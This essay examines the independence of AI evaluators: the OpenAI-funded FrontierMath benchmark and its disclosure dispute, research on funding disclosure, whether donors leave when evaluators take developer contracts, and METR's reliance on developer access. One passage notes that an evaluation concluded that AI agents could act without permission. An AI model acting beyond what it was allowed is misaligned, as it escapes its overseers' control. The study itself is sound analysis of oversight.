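When Epoch released the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, it did not mention that OpenAI had commissioned the work. More than 60 mathematicians had written new problems for the benchmark, which Epoch kept unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. The best models solved no more than 2% of the problems.

On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the benchmark's problems. The same day Epoch updated its paper with a note thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch had not yet explained who owned the problems or who could see them.

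In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, that the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's funding. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding or data access until around the launch of o3. In a reply reproduced in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model*, he added that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

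A few days later Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave the main terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except that Epoch would withhold the solutions to a set of 50 it was still finalising.
- Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores. It needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else.
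- Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before the November launch and received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement.
- The agreement allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

OpenAI had also agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally, according to Besiroglu.

The contract explains why Epoch kept quiet in public, but not why it told so few of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, which it was free to do. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted that Epoch had told only contributors who explicitly asked.

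OpenAI's control over the announcement also mattered. For six weeks reporters and researchers discussed FrontierMath as an independent test, and they learned of the connection on the day OpenAI used the test to advertise a model. A payer that can decide when the public hears about a payment can let a group build a reputation for independence first, though OpenAI may not have planned this when it signed the contract.

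### Four complaints

Some critics objected to the money itself. They thought a group that informs the public about AI shouldn't help a developer measure its progress in mathematics, because a good measure helps the developer make faster progress. They would have been just as unhappy if Epoch had named OpenAI in November. Others said they could accept the money and objected only to Epoch hiding it.

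Disclosing OpenAI's funding at launch would have fully answered the complaint about secrecy. Epoch would have lost some goodwill from the first group of critics, and might have lost the contract if OpenAI had insisted on confidentiality. Besiroglu's remark about negotiating harder implies that he thought better terms were available. Epoch would have needed only the right to name its funder from the start, which is one of the protective terms that evaluators now ask for.

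The third complaint was about OpenAI's access to the data. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" in an interview quoted in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025). He wanted OpenAI to explain how much of a competitive advantage its access had given it, and whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly. Earlier disclosure would have warned readers to treat the 25% score with caution, but OpenAI would still have had problems and answers that its competitors couldn't see.

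The mathematicians had a different grievance, because they had contributed their work without knowing who would own it. Epoch paid contributors something like $300 to $1,000, according to *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a forum post from January 2025. Some might have refused to work for OpenAI at any price, and others might have asked for more than they would accept from a nonprofit. They needed to know before they started writing problems, so a public statement in November would have come too late for them.

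Besiroglu said Epoch had told some mathematicians that it had funding from an AI developer, without naming the developer. Telling the mathematicians what Epoch was free to disclose would have helped, but perhaps not enough, because a mathematician might happily write problems for one AI company and refuse to write them for another.

### What OpenAI's access was worth

The promise not to train on the problems was narrower than critics wanted. A developer that keeps such a promise can still use a benchmark to compare versions of a model and keep the changes that raise the score. An OpenAI researcher denied that this had happened with the models in question. According to a timeline compiled by bruce, an Effective Altruism Forum user, the researcher said that OpenAI had downloaded FrontierMath long after finalising o3's training data, and had looked at the results only after choosing the final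 version. The denial was specific and came from someone in a position to know, but outsiders couldn't check it and it didn't cover future models.

The usual safeguard is a held-out set of problems that the developer hasn't seen, like the private tasks SecureBio keeps to check whether a model has trained on its other tasks. Besiroglu's apology gave the impression that Epoch already had such a set, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said the team was still developing it. He believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it yet. The mistake may have been innocent, but it was a bad one to make in an apology for poor communication.

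The economist Paul Romer thought even the planned set was a sham. OpenAI would receive the statements of all 50 problems and, as Romer pointed out in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, could pay other mathematicians to solve them. Epoch could have avoided this once, by testing a model before handing over the statements, but the objection holds for every later model.

Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. He was wrong about at least the public version, which scored about 10% in Epoch's own test, published in April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* took the gap between this figure and OpenAI's as a reason to look closely at benchmark claims. The gap isn't good evidence of cheating, because Epoch suggested several innocent explanations. OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and the two tests used different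 selections of problems, 180 in one and 290 in the other. Still, Epoch published a figure less than half its client's, which a captured evaluator would have been reluctant to do.

Later scores give a better idea of what the access was worth. By the time OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro came out, OpenAI had all 290 problems in the main set, which Epoch calls Tiers 1–3, and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 harder problems in Tier 4, with solutions, while Epoch kept the other 20 entirely to itself. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* breaks down the model's results accordingly:

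| Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch withheld them |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 it couldn't. Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* finds no evidence of over-fitting (a score inflated by familiarity with the particular problems).

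The Tier 4 results are reassuring, and they avoid Romer's objection because OpenAI didn't have even the statements of those 20 problems. But the withheld problems may have been easier. If so, a model with an unfair advantage on the other 28 could still have scored lower on those than on the withheld 20. One way to check is to compare competitors' scores on the same two groups, since those companies had seen neither.

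The results for Tiers 1–3 are less conclusive. The smaller group has only 53 problems, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval for the difference that runs from about 5 points in favour of the withheld problems to about 25 points in favour of the others. The scores are therefore consistent with both no advantage and a large one.

### What Epoch changed

Epoch's first promises, in January 2025, were to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data before they took part, and to announce both publicly without being asked.

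In June Epoch went further. Sevilla wrote that OpenAI being the only AI company with access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". Epoch committed to keeping ownership of future benchmarks and giving AI companies equal access, either by publishing a benchmark or by selling access to any company that wanted it. It also promised to name the funders of a benchmark clearly when releasing it. Keeping ownership is the more important commitment because it addresses a complaint that disclosure couldn't resolve.

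Sevilla's admission also suggests that OpenAI got less for its money than it might have hoped. It paid for a test that could have been impressive evidence of its models' ability, then weakened that evidence by keeping the answers. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its scores has its own reason to give up some control, although OpenAI may have valued private testing more than publicity.

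The new rules left the old contract in place, and OpenAI remained the only AI company with access to Tier 4, though Epoch withheld a larger share of those problems. FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch launched in July 2026, was its first chance to apply the rules to a successor. It consists of unsolved problems, so Epoch has no answers to give a sponsor. A program for each problem checks the solutions that models propose. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch developed the new benchmark independently, owns it outright and will sell access to the checking programs to anyone.

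At launch OpenAI was the only buyer. Its competitors could have bought the same access, which answers the charge of favouritism. But the result resembles the old arrangement in one respect, because OpenAI could check its models' attempts as often as it liked while other companies waited for Epoch to test theirs. Epoch invites potential buyers to write for details without listing a price, so outsiders can't tell whether the price put anyone off.

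Epoch also now discloses the connection where readers will see the scores. Its results page for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a fuller statement of the conflict of interest. Several of its posts about new records give the exact number of problems that OpenAI has. *Work with our experts*, Epoch's page for prospective clients, presents FrontierMath, "commissioned by OpenAI", as an example of what Epoch can do.

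### Whether people went on using Epoch's work

Epoch's main donor, Coefficient Giving, kept funding it. In April 2025, three months after the apology, Coefficient gave Epoch $8.5 million, about twice its grant of a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*. It had also given $70,000 in March specifically to improve FrontierMath.

Other organisations also kept working with Epoch. METR, which refuses money from developers, worked with Epoch on a software engineering benchmark in 2025, and xAI had Epoch evaluate models the same year. In 2026 Google DeepMind had Epoch test its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath, even though a competitor owned the original problems. Our World in Data, a widely used source of public statistics, republishes the FrontierMath scores and tells readers that OpenAI funded the benchmark, which tests OpenAI's models among others.

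All this suggests that late disclosure need not ruin a group, but it doesn't show that everyone trusts Epoch as much as before. FrontierMath had few substitutes, so a researcher who needed a hard mathematics test might have used it despite some doubts. A reader could also accept Epoch's scores for Google's models while discounting those for OpenAI's, which is roughly what Sevilla said had happened.

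It is also unclear from the grants how much the apology helped, because in the same period Epoch disclosed more, changed its rules and continued to produce work that people wanted. Donors who knew the staff may have concluded that the staff had made an honest mistake under pressure from a powerful client, and might have thought so even without the reforms.

The mathematicians are the hardest group to assess because there is no public count of how many would have refused the work or later declined to write more problems. Epoch promised to contact them individually, but no later statement could give them back the chance to refuse before doing the work.

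### A group that named its funders at launch

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families about technology, took the opposite approach when it launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in 2026. The institute tests the risks that AI products pose to children, so it isn't an alignment organisation, but its funding resembles that of some alignment groups. Common Sense Media named Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as "industry-related funders" in its launch announcement, and said the institute alone was responsible for its standards and research. A CNN report carried by KRDO, a local television station, put the starting budget at $20 million a year. The institute's list of funders, published by Common Sense Media, separates companies from philanthropists but doesn't show how much each gave.

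No dispute like the one over FrontierMath seems to have followed. The blogger John Gruber (2026) quoted a new employee's own account of the company funding, but his complaint there was about the Biden administration's AI order, which one of the institute's staff had helped write. He thought the order had achieved nothing. In July, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center agreed to collaborate with the institute on research (Berkman Klein Center, *Announcing New Research Initiative Focused on AI and Youth Safety*, 2026). The centre might have worried about its reputation, but it evidently found the arrangement acceptable.

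Common Sense has also criticised its funders' products. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* reports that Common Sense rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk". Unfavourable ratings don't prove independence, for the same reasons that apply to any paid report that embarrasses the payer.

The quiet reaction is consistent with the idea that early disclosure prevents a scandal, but the cases differ in other ways. Epoch gave OpenAI the answers to a test of OpenAI's own models, and there is no sign that the institute gives it anything similar. The institute's list of funders also doesn't show that its parent organisation, Common Sense Media, has been a political ally of OpenAI. In January 2026, the two openly merged their competing California ballot measures on children's AI safety into one (Common Sense Media, 2026).

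### How readers discount industry money

Avoiding a scandal is easier than keeping readers' full trust. In medicine, researchers have tested how readers respond when they learn at the outset that a company paid for a study. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, of whom 269 replied. They varied the quality of the trial (high, medium or low) and the funding statement, which named a drug company, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US government's medical research agency) or gave no source.

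The physicians trusted the same trial less when the summary said a company had paid for it. The odds that they would rate the trial as rigorous were 37% lower than when the summary named no funder, and the odds that they would be willing to prescribe the drug were 32% lower. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe it were also 48% lower with company funding than with NIH funding. All these differences were statistically significant.

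Physicians discounted industry-funded trials by about the same amount whether the trials were good or bad. This may be justified, though it seems unfair to careful researchers who take industry money. The Cochrane review of drug trials found that ordinary measures of quality didn't explain why sponsored studies were more favourable, so physicians have some reason to be cautious about even a well-designed sponsored trial. The experiment can't show whether they discounted by the right amount, because it had no true answer to compare their judgments with.

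Trial quality still mattered more to the physicians than who paid. The odds that a physician would be willing to prescribe the drug were about three times as high for a high-quality trial as for a medium-quality one. If the two effects multiply, the odds for a high-quality trial with company money would be about twice those for a medium-quality trial with no stated source, so good work could more than make up for the loss of trust. An AI evaluator would find it harder to make up for that loss through quality, because few legislators can judge a test for scheming, whereas a physician can read how many patients a trial enrolled and whether they knew which drug they were taking.

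The experiment also compared trials on paper, and its readers had no history with the researchers. A reader who has followed METR or Apollo for years may pay much less attention to a line about funding. A physician who discounts a trial can look for another trial of the same drug, but an official who distrusts the only pre-release report on a model may have no alternative.

### How disclosure can make advice worse

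Kesselheim's team couldn't observe whether researchers behave differently after disclosing a payment, because the trials were invented. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied both advisers and the people they advised. Students estimated the value of the coins in several jars, seeing each jar only briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. The advisers gave suggested values to the estimators, who earned more for accurate answers.

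Some advisers also earned more if the estimator was accurate. Others had a conflict of interest because they earned more if the estimator guessed high. The researchers told half of the estimators with conflicted advisers about this incentive, and each adviser knew whether their estimator had been told.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16.50 | $14.20 |
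| High estimate, undisclosed | $20.20 | $16.80 |
| High estimate, disclosed | $24.20 | $18.10 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical. They estimated about $6 below the advice when they knew of the conflict, compared with a little over $3 when they didn't. But the advisers raised their suggestions by $4, which more than cancelled the extra scepticism. Estimators who knew about the conflict made higher estimates and earned less than those who didn't, while their advisers earned more.

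Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. Disclosure may also ease the adviser's conscience, since the listener has been warned and can take responsibility for what happens next.

An evaluator is unlikely to behave exactly as the students did. The students had little reputation to protect and gave a single number that nobody expected them to justify. Staff at METR and Apollo sign their reports, and other experts read them.

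The second explanation seems more relevant. An evaluator that has printed the client's name and the fee on the first page may feel it has dealt with the conflict, review its report less carefully, and miss wording that is too generous to the client, all without anyone lying. A sensible group would add disclosure to its other safeguards and be suspicious of any proposal to relax one of them because readers now know who paid.

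Nobody appears to have run either experiment with reports on AI models. The first would be fairly easy to adapt. Researchers could give officials the same short safety report, tell some that the developer had paid for it and others that a foundation had, and ask whether they would let the model go on sale. They could also reveal the payment to some officials only after they had read the report, to measure how much the delay reduces trust.

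### What readers can do with a disclosure

Disclosing who paid for a report doesn't tell readers whether to discount it. Suppose two paid evaluators each report that a model resisted 90% of attacks. The first reported what it measured, but the second measured 80% and added ten points to please the client. A reader who knows that about half of paid evaluators do this might subtract five points from both reports, and the resulting 85% would be too low for the first and too high for the second.

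Epoch's later posts on FrontierMath are more useful because they identify which problems OpenAI has seen and report how its models did on the rest. A sceptical reader can look for the effect of that access instead of guessing at it from OpenAI's involvement. The Tiers 1–3 results show that the answer can still be imprecise, but an imprecise answer with a known margin of error is better than general unease. An evaluator of monitoring systems might similarly list the tests the developer suggested and report their results separately from the results of tests the evaluator chose.

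Some disclosures are harder to use. Epoch states on its funding page that its diversified portfolio includes semiconductor and AI stocks, so that it will have more to spend if AI turns out to matter a great deal. Epoch deserves credit for disclosing this, but someone looking up a model's mathematics score can hardly tell whether those investments might influence the result, or in which direction.

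Knowing that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath also didn't help readers find the benchmark's largest known fault. In June 2026, about 18 months after acknowledging OpenAI's support, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the benchmark, after an AI-assisted review flagged errors. Independent mathematicians couldn't check most of the problems because they were private. OpenAI did have most of the problems and solutions, and it hired Epoch to audit FrontierMath's data that same year, so its money may have helped to fix errors that disclosing its funding couldn't reveal.

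## Whether donors leave when developer contracts arrive

Epoch AI kept its main donor after the dispute over FrontierMath, but one loyal donor doesn't show how donors usually react to developers' money. Economists say that a new source of income crowds out an old one when its arrival makes the old one shrink. A contract with a developer could crowd out an alignment organisation's donations for three reasons:

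- Donors distrust the group's findings because a developer is now paying it.
- Donors still trust the group but think it no longer needs their money.
- The group stops fundraising, because it has enough money or because its leaders are busy with the contract.

Distrust is the only one of the three reasons for leaving that involves a loss of credibility, but the developer's share of the group's income rises whatever reason donors have for leaving. A group could therefore come to depend on a developer even if all its former donors still believed its reports.

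When donors leave because they think a group can manage without them, the result may be good, since they can then fund research that no company would pay for. Supporters of accepting developers' money hope this will happen.

A group whose donors distrust its contract might have to give up the contract to win them back, whereas a group that has stopped fundraising only has to start again. Apollo's leaders spent a lot of time fundraising in its first year, so a group with a good contract might understandably stop.

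### Evidence from other nonprofits

Most research on crowding out is about government grants. *Government support and charitable donations*, a review of that research, reports that about two-thirds of earlier estimates showed a negative correlation between government support and donations. Correlations like these can mislead. After a hurricane, for example, the government and private donors both give more to relief charities, which could hide any donations lost because of the grants.

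*Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) uses the tax returns of 8,062 American charities between 1985 and 2002, in fields such as housing, food aid and employment. To isolate the effect of grants on donations, Andreoni and Payne used changes in grants that they could predict from the seniority of a state's members of Congress, which may affect how much federal money reaches local charities but shouldn't directly affect how generous local people feel. By this method, an extra $1,000 in grants reduced a charity's donations by about $757. A simple comparison, without the adjustment, suggested that donations rose by $25.

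Donations fell almost entirely because charities cut back on fundraising. A $1,000 grant led a charity to spend $141 less on fundraising, and each dollar of fundraising brought in about $5.64, so the cut cost it roughly $800 in donations. That is slightly more than the whole fall, which implies that the grants themselves did not put donors off. Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments could prevent much of the loss by requiring charities to keep fundraising after they receive a grant.

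The exact figures are uncertain. The standard error implies a 95% interval of about $180 to $1,340 in lost donations per $1,000 of grants. Congressional seniority also predicted grants rather weakly, and states with more senior Democrats received less, the opposite of what most people would expect. When Andreoni and Payne added environmental charities to the sample, the estimated loss rose to more than $1,200. The finding that fundraising accounts for most of the loss was more robust than the estimated size of the loss.

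Government grants resemble developers' grants more than they resemble developers' contracts. Andreoni and Payne left payments under government contracts out of their measure of grants, because charities report those payments as income from services. Three differences matter here:

- A contract obliges the group to do a job, so it leaves less spare money and gives the group less reason to stop fundraising.
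- A government grant may reassure donors that somebody has vetted the charity, whereas a contract with a developer may make them suspicious.
- Someone who gives $50 to a food bank probably doesn't know whether it won a grant that year. A foundation that gives an evaluator $2 million can ask who else is paying.

All of these suggest that a developer's contract would reduce fundraising less than a government grant does, but put donors off more.

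Studies of nonprofits' commercial income are more relevant, though they disagree. *Determinants of donations in private nonprofit markets* (Okten and Weisbrod, 2000) used tax data from 1982 to 1994 on nonprofits in seven industries, including hospitals and higher education. It found that income from selling services generally didn't reduce donations, and that in most industries donations rose with it. One possible reason is that a good hospital attracts both patients and donors. An evaluator with an excellent reputation could similarly attract both contracts and donations, even if a few donors left because of the contracts.

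Hung (2021), in *Decomposing the Effect of Commercialization on Nonprofit Donations*, found that each extra dollar of commercial income reduced donations to American human service organisations by 14 cents. Cuts in fundraising explained at most 16% of this drop. The other 12 cents or so probably reflects donors' own decisions, but the figure doesn't show whether those donors disliked the commercial work or thought the charity could now manage without their money.

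Even these studies can't show how donors react when a group takes money from a company it is supposed to judge. A homeless shelter that runs a café may look a little less charitable, but donors to an evaluator also have reason to suspect that the company's money influences its findings. For them, 14 cents may be too low an estimate.

### When a contract costs more than it brings in

Dogwood is an invented alignment organisation that receives $8 million a year in donations. It takes a $2 million contract from a developer for work that costs $1.6 million, which leaves it $0.4 million to spend as it likes. Losing 5% of its donations, also $0.4 million, would cancel that gain.

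| Donations lost | Donations left | Money for Dogwood's own work | Contract's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8.0 million | $8.4 million | 20% |
| 5% | $7.6 million | $8.0 million | 21% |
| 10% | $7.2 million | $7.6 million | 22% |
| 25% | $6.0 million | $6.4 million | 25% |

At a 25% loss, Dogwood's total income would be $8 million, the same as before the contract. Its accounts would look healthy, but it would have 20% less to spend on its own work and would depend on a developer for a quarter of its income.

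Suppose a group has donations *D* and takes a contract with price *R* and cost *C*. It breaks even if it loses a share of its donations equal to (*R* − *C*) / *D*. If it loses a share *f*, the contract provides *R* / (*R* + (1 − *f*)*D*) of its income. A group that charges only what the work costs, as SecureBio says it does for some assessments, has a break-even share of zero, so any lost donation leaves it with less money for everything else. A higher price lets the group lose more donations before it is financially worse off, but it may also make donors more suspicious.

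At Hung's estimate of 14 cents in lost donations per contract dollar, a $2 million contract would cost Dogwood $280,000, or 3.5% of its donations, and leave a gain of only $120,000. If its donors reacted twice as strongly, Dogwood would lose $160,000.

But few alignment organisations would lose donations in such small steps, because many rely on a handful of large donors. If four foundations each gave Dogwood $2 million, it would lose either nothing or at least a quarter of its donations. A 20% chance of losing one foundation would cancel the expected gain. Dogwood's managers would do better to call the four foundations before signing than to rely on an average from thousands of charities.

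The formula also assumes that Dogwood would have done none of the work without the contract. If Dogwood would have done half of it anyway, the contract saves it $0.8 million. The gain is then $1.2 million, and Dogwood could lose 15% of its donations before it was worse off. This matters for evaluators because developers often want tests that an evaluator would like to run anyway.

Other benefits are harder to quantify. The contract might give Dogwood access to an unreleased model, or teach its staff how developers build their safeguards. Dogwood could count these as a reduction in *C*, though it would be tempted to choose whatever number justified the contract. It should count only benefits it wouldn't get without the contract, since developers have given METR access without paying it.

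The formula also leaves out time. Suppose the contract lasts a year, but donors who gave 2% of Dogwood's donations never come back. Dogwood loses $160,000 a year, and after two and a half years it has lost the whole $0.4 million. The formula measures only Dogwood's finances, not the good that departing donors may do elsewhere.

### What funders say about developers' money

There seems to be no documented case of a donor leaving an alignment organisation because it signed a contract with a developer. No funder of alignment research appears to have published a rule that bars or limits its grantees' income from developers. Some philanthropists evidently accept such contracts, since they still fund part of the work at Epoch and Apollo.

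The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that donors don't leave. A foundation that doesn't renew a grant rarely publishes its reasons, and the group that lost the grant has little to gain by announcing that a donor no longer trusts it. Some donors may also have no formal rule against developer contracts but quietly give more to groups without them, and outsiders wouldn't know why.

Several funds have told their donors that independence from developers is a reason to give. In December 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to researchers and new projects, published *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*. It argues that developers pay their own staff to do much of the technical safety research, and that outside researchers may be more comfortable criticising developers, although people who hope for a job at one may hold back.

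The AI Risk Mitigation Fund makes a similar argument in *The case for independent AI safety funding*, and says developers have an incentive to prefer safety measures that help them financially. The AI Safety Research Fund, a small fund that began seeking donations in 2025, lists its lack of ties to AI companies as its first selling point. It also says developers' money "hurts trust" in the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund.

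The AI Risk Mitigation Fund and the AI Safety Research Fund advertise their own independence, so they must think that some donors care about it. But they don't promise to avoid grantees with links to developers. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund counts it as a success that some earlier grantees later collaborated with major developers or worked at them. Aether, one of the first research groups that the AI Safety Research Fund wanted to support, had advisers from Google DeepMind and Apollo. A donor to either fund could reasonably want researchers to work with developers but be paid by somebody else.

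It is unclear how well independence from developers works as a fundraising argument. The AI Safety Research Fund's first target was $25,000 in pledges, and it hoped to reach more than $1 million a year later. The Long-Term Future Fund announced in 2026 that it was closing, having made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million since 2017. EA Funds, which ran it, explained that the fund's identity was closely tied to the people in charge, so the closure doesn't show that donors had lost interest in independence. But EA Funds' appeal for the replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, asks donors to support new projects that larger funders overlook and doesn't mention independence from developers.

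Independence can also mean not relying on other philanthropists. In a 2023 appeal for the Long-Term Future Fund and a sister fund, Linch, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that EA Funds wanted to rely less on other funders in its field. Linch later reported that the two funds were no longer very short of money for the next six months or so. Some donors may have valued this independence, but the appeal also gave them other reasons to donate. METR's fundraising success is just as hard to interpret.

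Funders are much more open about leaving work that no longer needs them. The Long-Term Future Fund said in 2024 that it would make fewer grants to early-career people who wanted to move into the field, and that it was glad others had taken over some of this work. It mentioned new training programmes and said companies, universities and governments were more willing to hire junior researchers. This is probably the closest a funder has come to saying that industry money crowded out its own, and distrust played no part in the decision.

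The Transformative AI Fund takes a similar view of organisations. It expects most of its grants to be below $150,000 and doesn't plan to concentrate on established groups that larger funders already serve well. An evaluator that grew quickly on developers' contracts could fall outside the fund's range even if the fund didn't object to them.

Research on public spending offers a faint parallel. ERNOP (2026), a network of philanthropy researchers, summarises a study which found that more donors support causes such as the environment and culture in countries where governments spend more on health and social protection. Perhaps donors look for other causes once they think the government has met basic needs. But the study compares countries rather than organisations, and it found no effect on how much people gave, overall or within particular fields of welfare.

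### Redwood Research's revenue

Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* confirm a 2026 claim that its revenue fell from about $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. At first, it looks as if its donors left.

| Year | Contributions | Income from services | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
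| 2021 | $13,900,000 | $0 | $2,341,569 | $11,562,679 |
| 2022 | $11,974,000 | $0 | $12,759,191 | $10,853,382 |
| 2023 | $9,398,000 | $343,734 | $12,590,834 | $8,298,895 |
| 2024 | $9,659 | $0 | $2,922,498 | $6,497,522 |

The timing of grants explains much of this. American charities generally record an unconditional grant as revenue when the donor promises it, even if the money has to last several years. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $10.7 million for Redwood over 18 months, a period that would have run into early 2024. Longterm Wiki, a website that compiles grant records, lists another $1.3 million from January 2022. The two amounts total $12 million, almost exactly what Redwood reported in contributions for the year, so Redwood apparently recorded the whole 18-month grant in 2022.

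The contributions for 2023 add up in the same way. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $5.3 million for general support, and Longterm Wiki lists a further $1.1 million. The remaining $3 million matches a grant Open Philanthropy made for Constellation, a shared office. Redwood's 2022 filing lists a head of Constellation operations among its staff, so Redwood probably received that grant too. If so, almost a third of its 2023 contributions were for office space rather than its own research.

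Redwood therefore entered 2024 with $8.3 million in net assets, enough for nearly three years at the rate it spent that year. It could operate without new donations and may not have asked for any. Its spending had fallen by about three-quarters, partly because several researchers had left during 2023 and partly, it seems, because it no longer paid for Constellation.

Timing can't explain everything, because Redwood could have received a new grant in 2024 and didn't. It may have decided to stay small and live on its reserves, or it may have asked Open Philanthropy for more money and been refused. If it was refused, it may have shrunk because it expected less money. The filings are consistent with both explanations.

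Redwood's revenue figures give little support to the idea that a developer's contract drove donors away. Its only income from services in these four years was $343,734 in 2023, or 3.4% of that year's revenue, while donors gave $9.4 million. ProPublica's summary doesn't identify the customers, who could have been developers paying for research or tenants paying for desks. In 2024 the income from services disappeared along with the donations. If clients had replaced donors, that income would have grown.

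A single year's revenue is also a poor measure of donors' confidence in a group with one main funder, such as Redwood. Counting the Constellation grant, Open Philanthropy appears to have supplied almost 90% of Redwood's contributions in 2022 and 2023, so Redwood's revenue in any year depended mostly on whether a large grant fell in that year. Over the four years, Redwood took in $36.0 million and spent $30.6 million.

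## Whether unpaid evaluators are independent of the companies that admit them

An evaluator that takes no money from developers has no fee to lose and no contract for its donors to object to, but it may still need a developer's permission to do its work. METR, for example, accepts no payment for its assessments, yet many of them depend on unreleased models, internal documents and conversations with staff, which only the developer can supply.

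### How access creates dependence

METR's updates page gives a rough idea of how much METR relies on this permission. Between January and early November 2026, METR posted 14 items there. Eight reported on reviews or tests that needed the cooperation of Anthropic or OpenAI, and six of those eight concerned Anthropic. METR also publishes research that needs nobody's permission, so these reviews and tests make up a smaller share of its whole output. Still, six of 14 is 43%, and most people would call a group dependent on a company that supplied 43% of its income.

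Access is also harder to replace than money, because nobody else has a developer's internal records. A developer can punish an evaluator without expelling it, by claiming to be too busy for a test of its next model, and outsiders couldn't tell whether that was true.

Confidentiality agreements also give the developer some control over publication. An evaluator usually has to promise not to reveal secret material before seeing it, so it must ask the developer which findings it may publish. It is then negotiating with a company whose next model it hopes to test in a few months.

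Depending on a developer for access can affect an evaluator's report even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose Birch, the invented evaluator that gets all its data from one developer, has a minor but embarrassing finding, and including it would raise the chance of losing next year's access by two percentage points. If Birch thinks a year of access is worth 100 such findings to the public, the expected loss from including this one equals two findings, so Birch should leave it out. It could reason the same way about 20 more. Its report would then omit all 21 findings, even if Birch cared only about the public.

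METR tested GPT-4 and Claude without a fee, but that did not make the tests a form of oversight. It saw early on that its access came with weak terms. Some people assumed that it had audited the models, and in 2024 it said that it had not. It had tested them under confidentiality agreements, with neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally expected the results to affect a release. It also couldn't retrain GPT-4 to look for hidden abilities, and never had access to the version that OpenAI released.

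### What METR left out of its Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, is unusually frank about these pressures. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which non-public details METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

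The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement, since earlier agreements had required it to submit some reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, as a notice rather than a request for permission, and METR made minor edits after hearing their comments. But METR also made several concessions:

- Any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved the non-public information about itself.
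- Companies could redact or anonymise that information. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR set a "relatively high bar" for the redactions it contested.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

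METR's reason was that its work relies on strong relationships with developers. It says it still stands by its claims and conclusions, and that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It wants later assessments, whoever runs them, to have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public can see.

A careful author would cut weak and irrelevant claims anyway, so METR could defend every omission. But it doesn't say whether it cut weak claims that flattered the companies just as readily. If it kept more of those, the report would be too favourable.

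The lack of comparisons is probably a bigger loss. Legislators and customers couldn't find out which of the four companies ran the greatest risks, so that company had little reason to catch up with the others.

The option to leave silently is harder to assess. Readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and left, or whether any of the four came close to leaving. While METR was writing the private reports, it knew that a company that disliked its private report could withdraw from the public report unnoticed. But some companies might never have joined without this option. The four that stayed had to accept an uncomfortable conclusion about what their AI agents could do without permission.

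Some evidence also suggests that METR will publish harsh judgements of a company that admits it. Eleven days before the Frontier Risk Report, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic gave METR extra non-public material for the review, but METR did not think the argument adequately supported this conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is a single case, and cutting METR off would have damaged Anthropic's reputation for safety.

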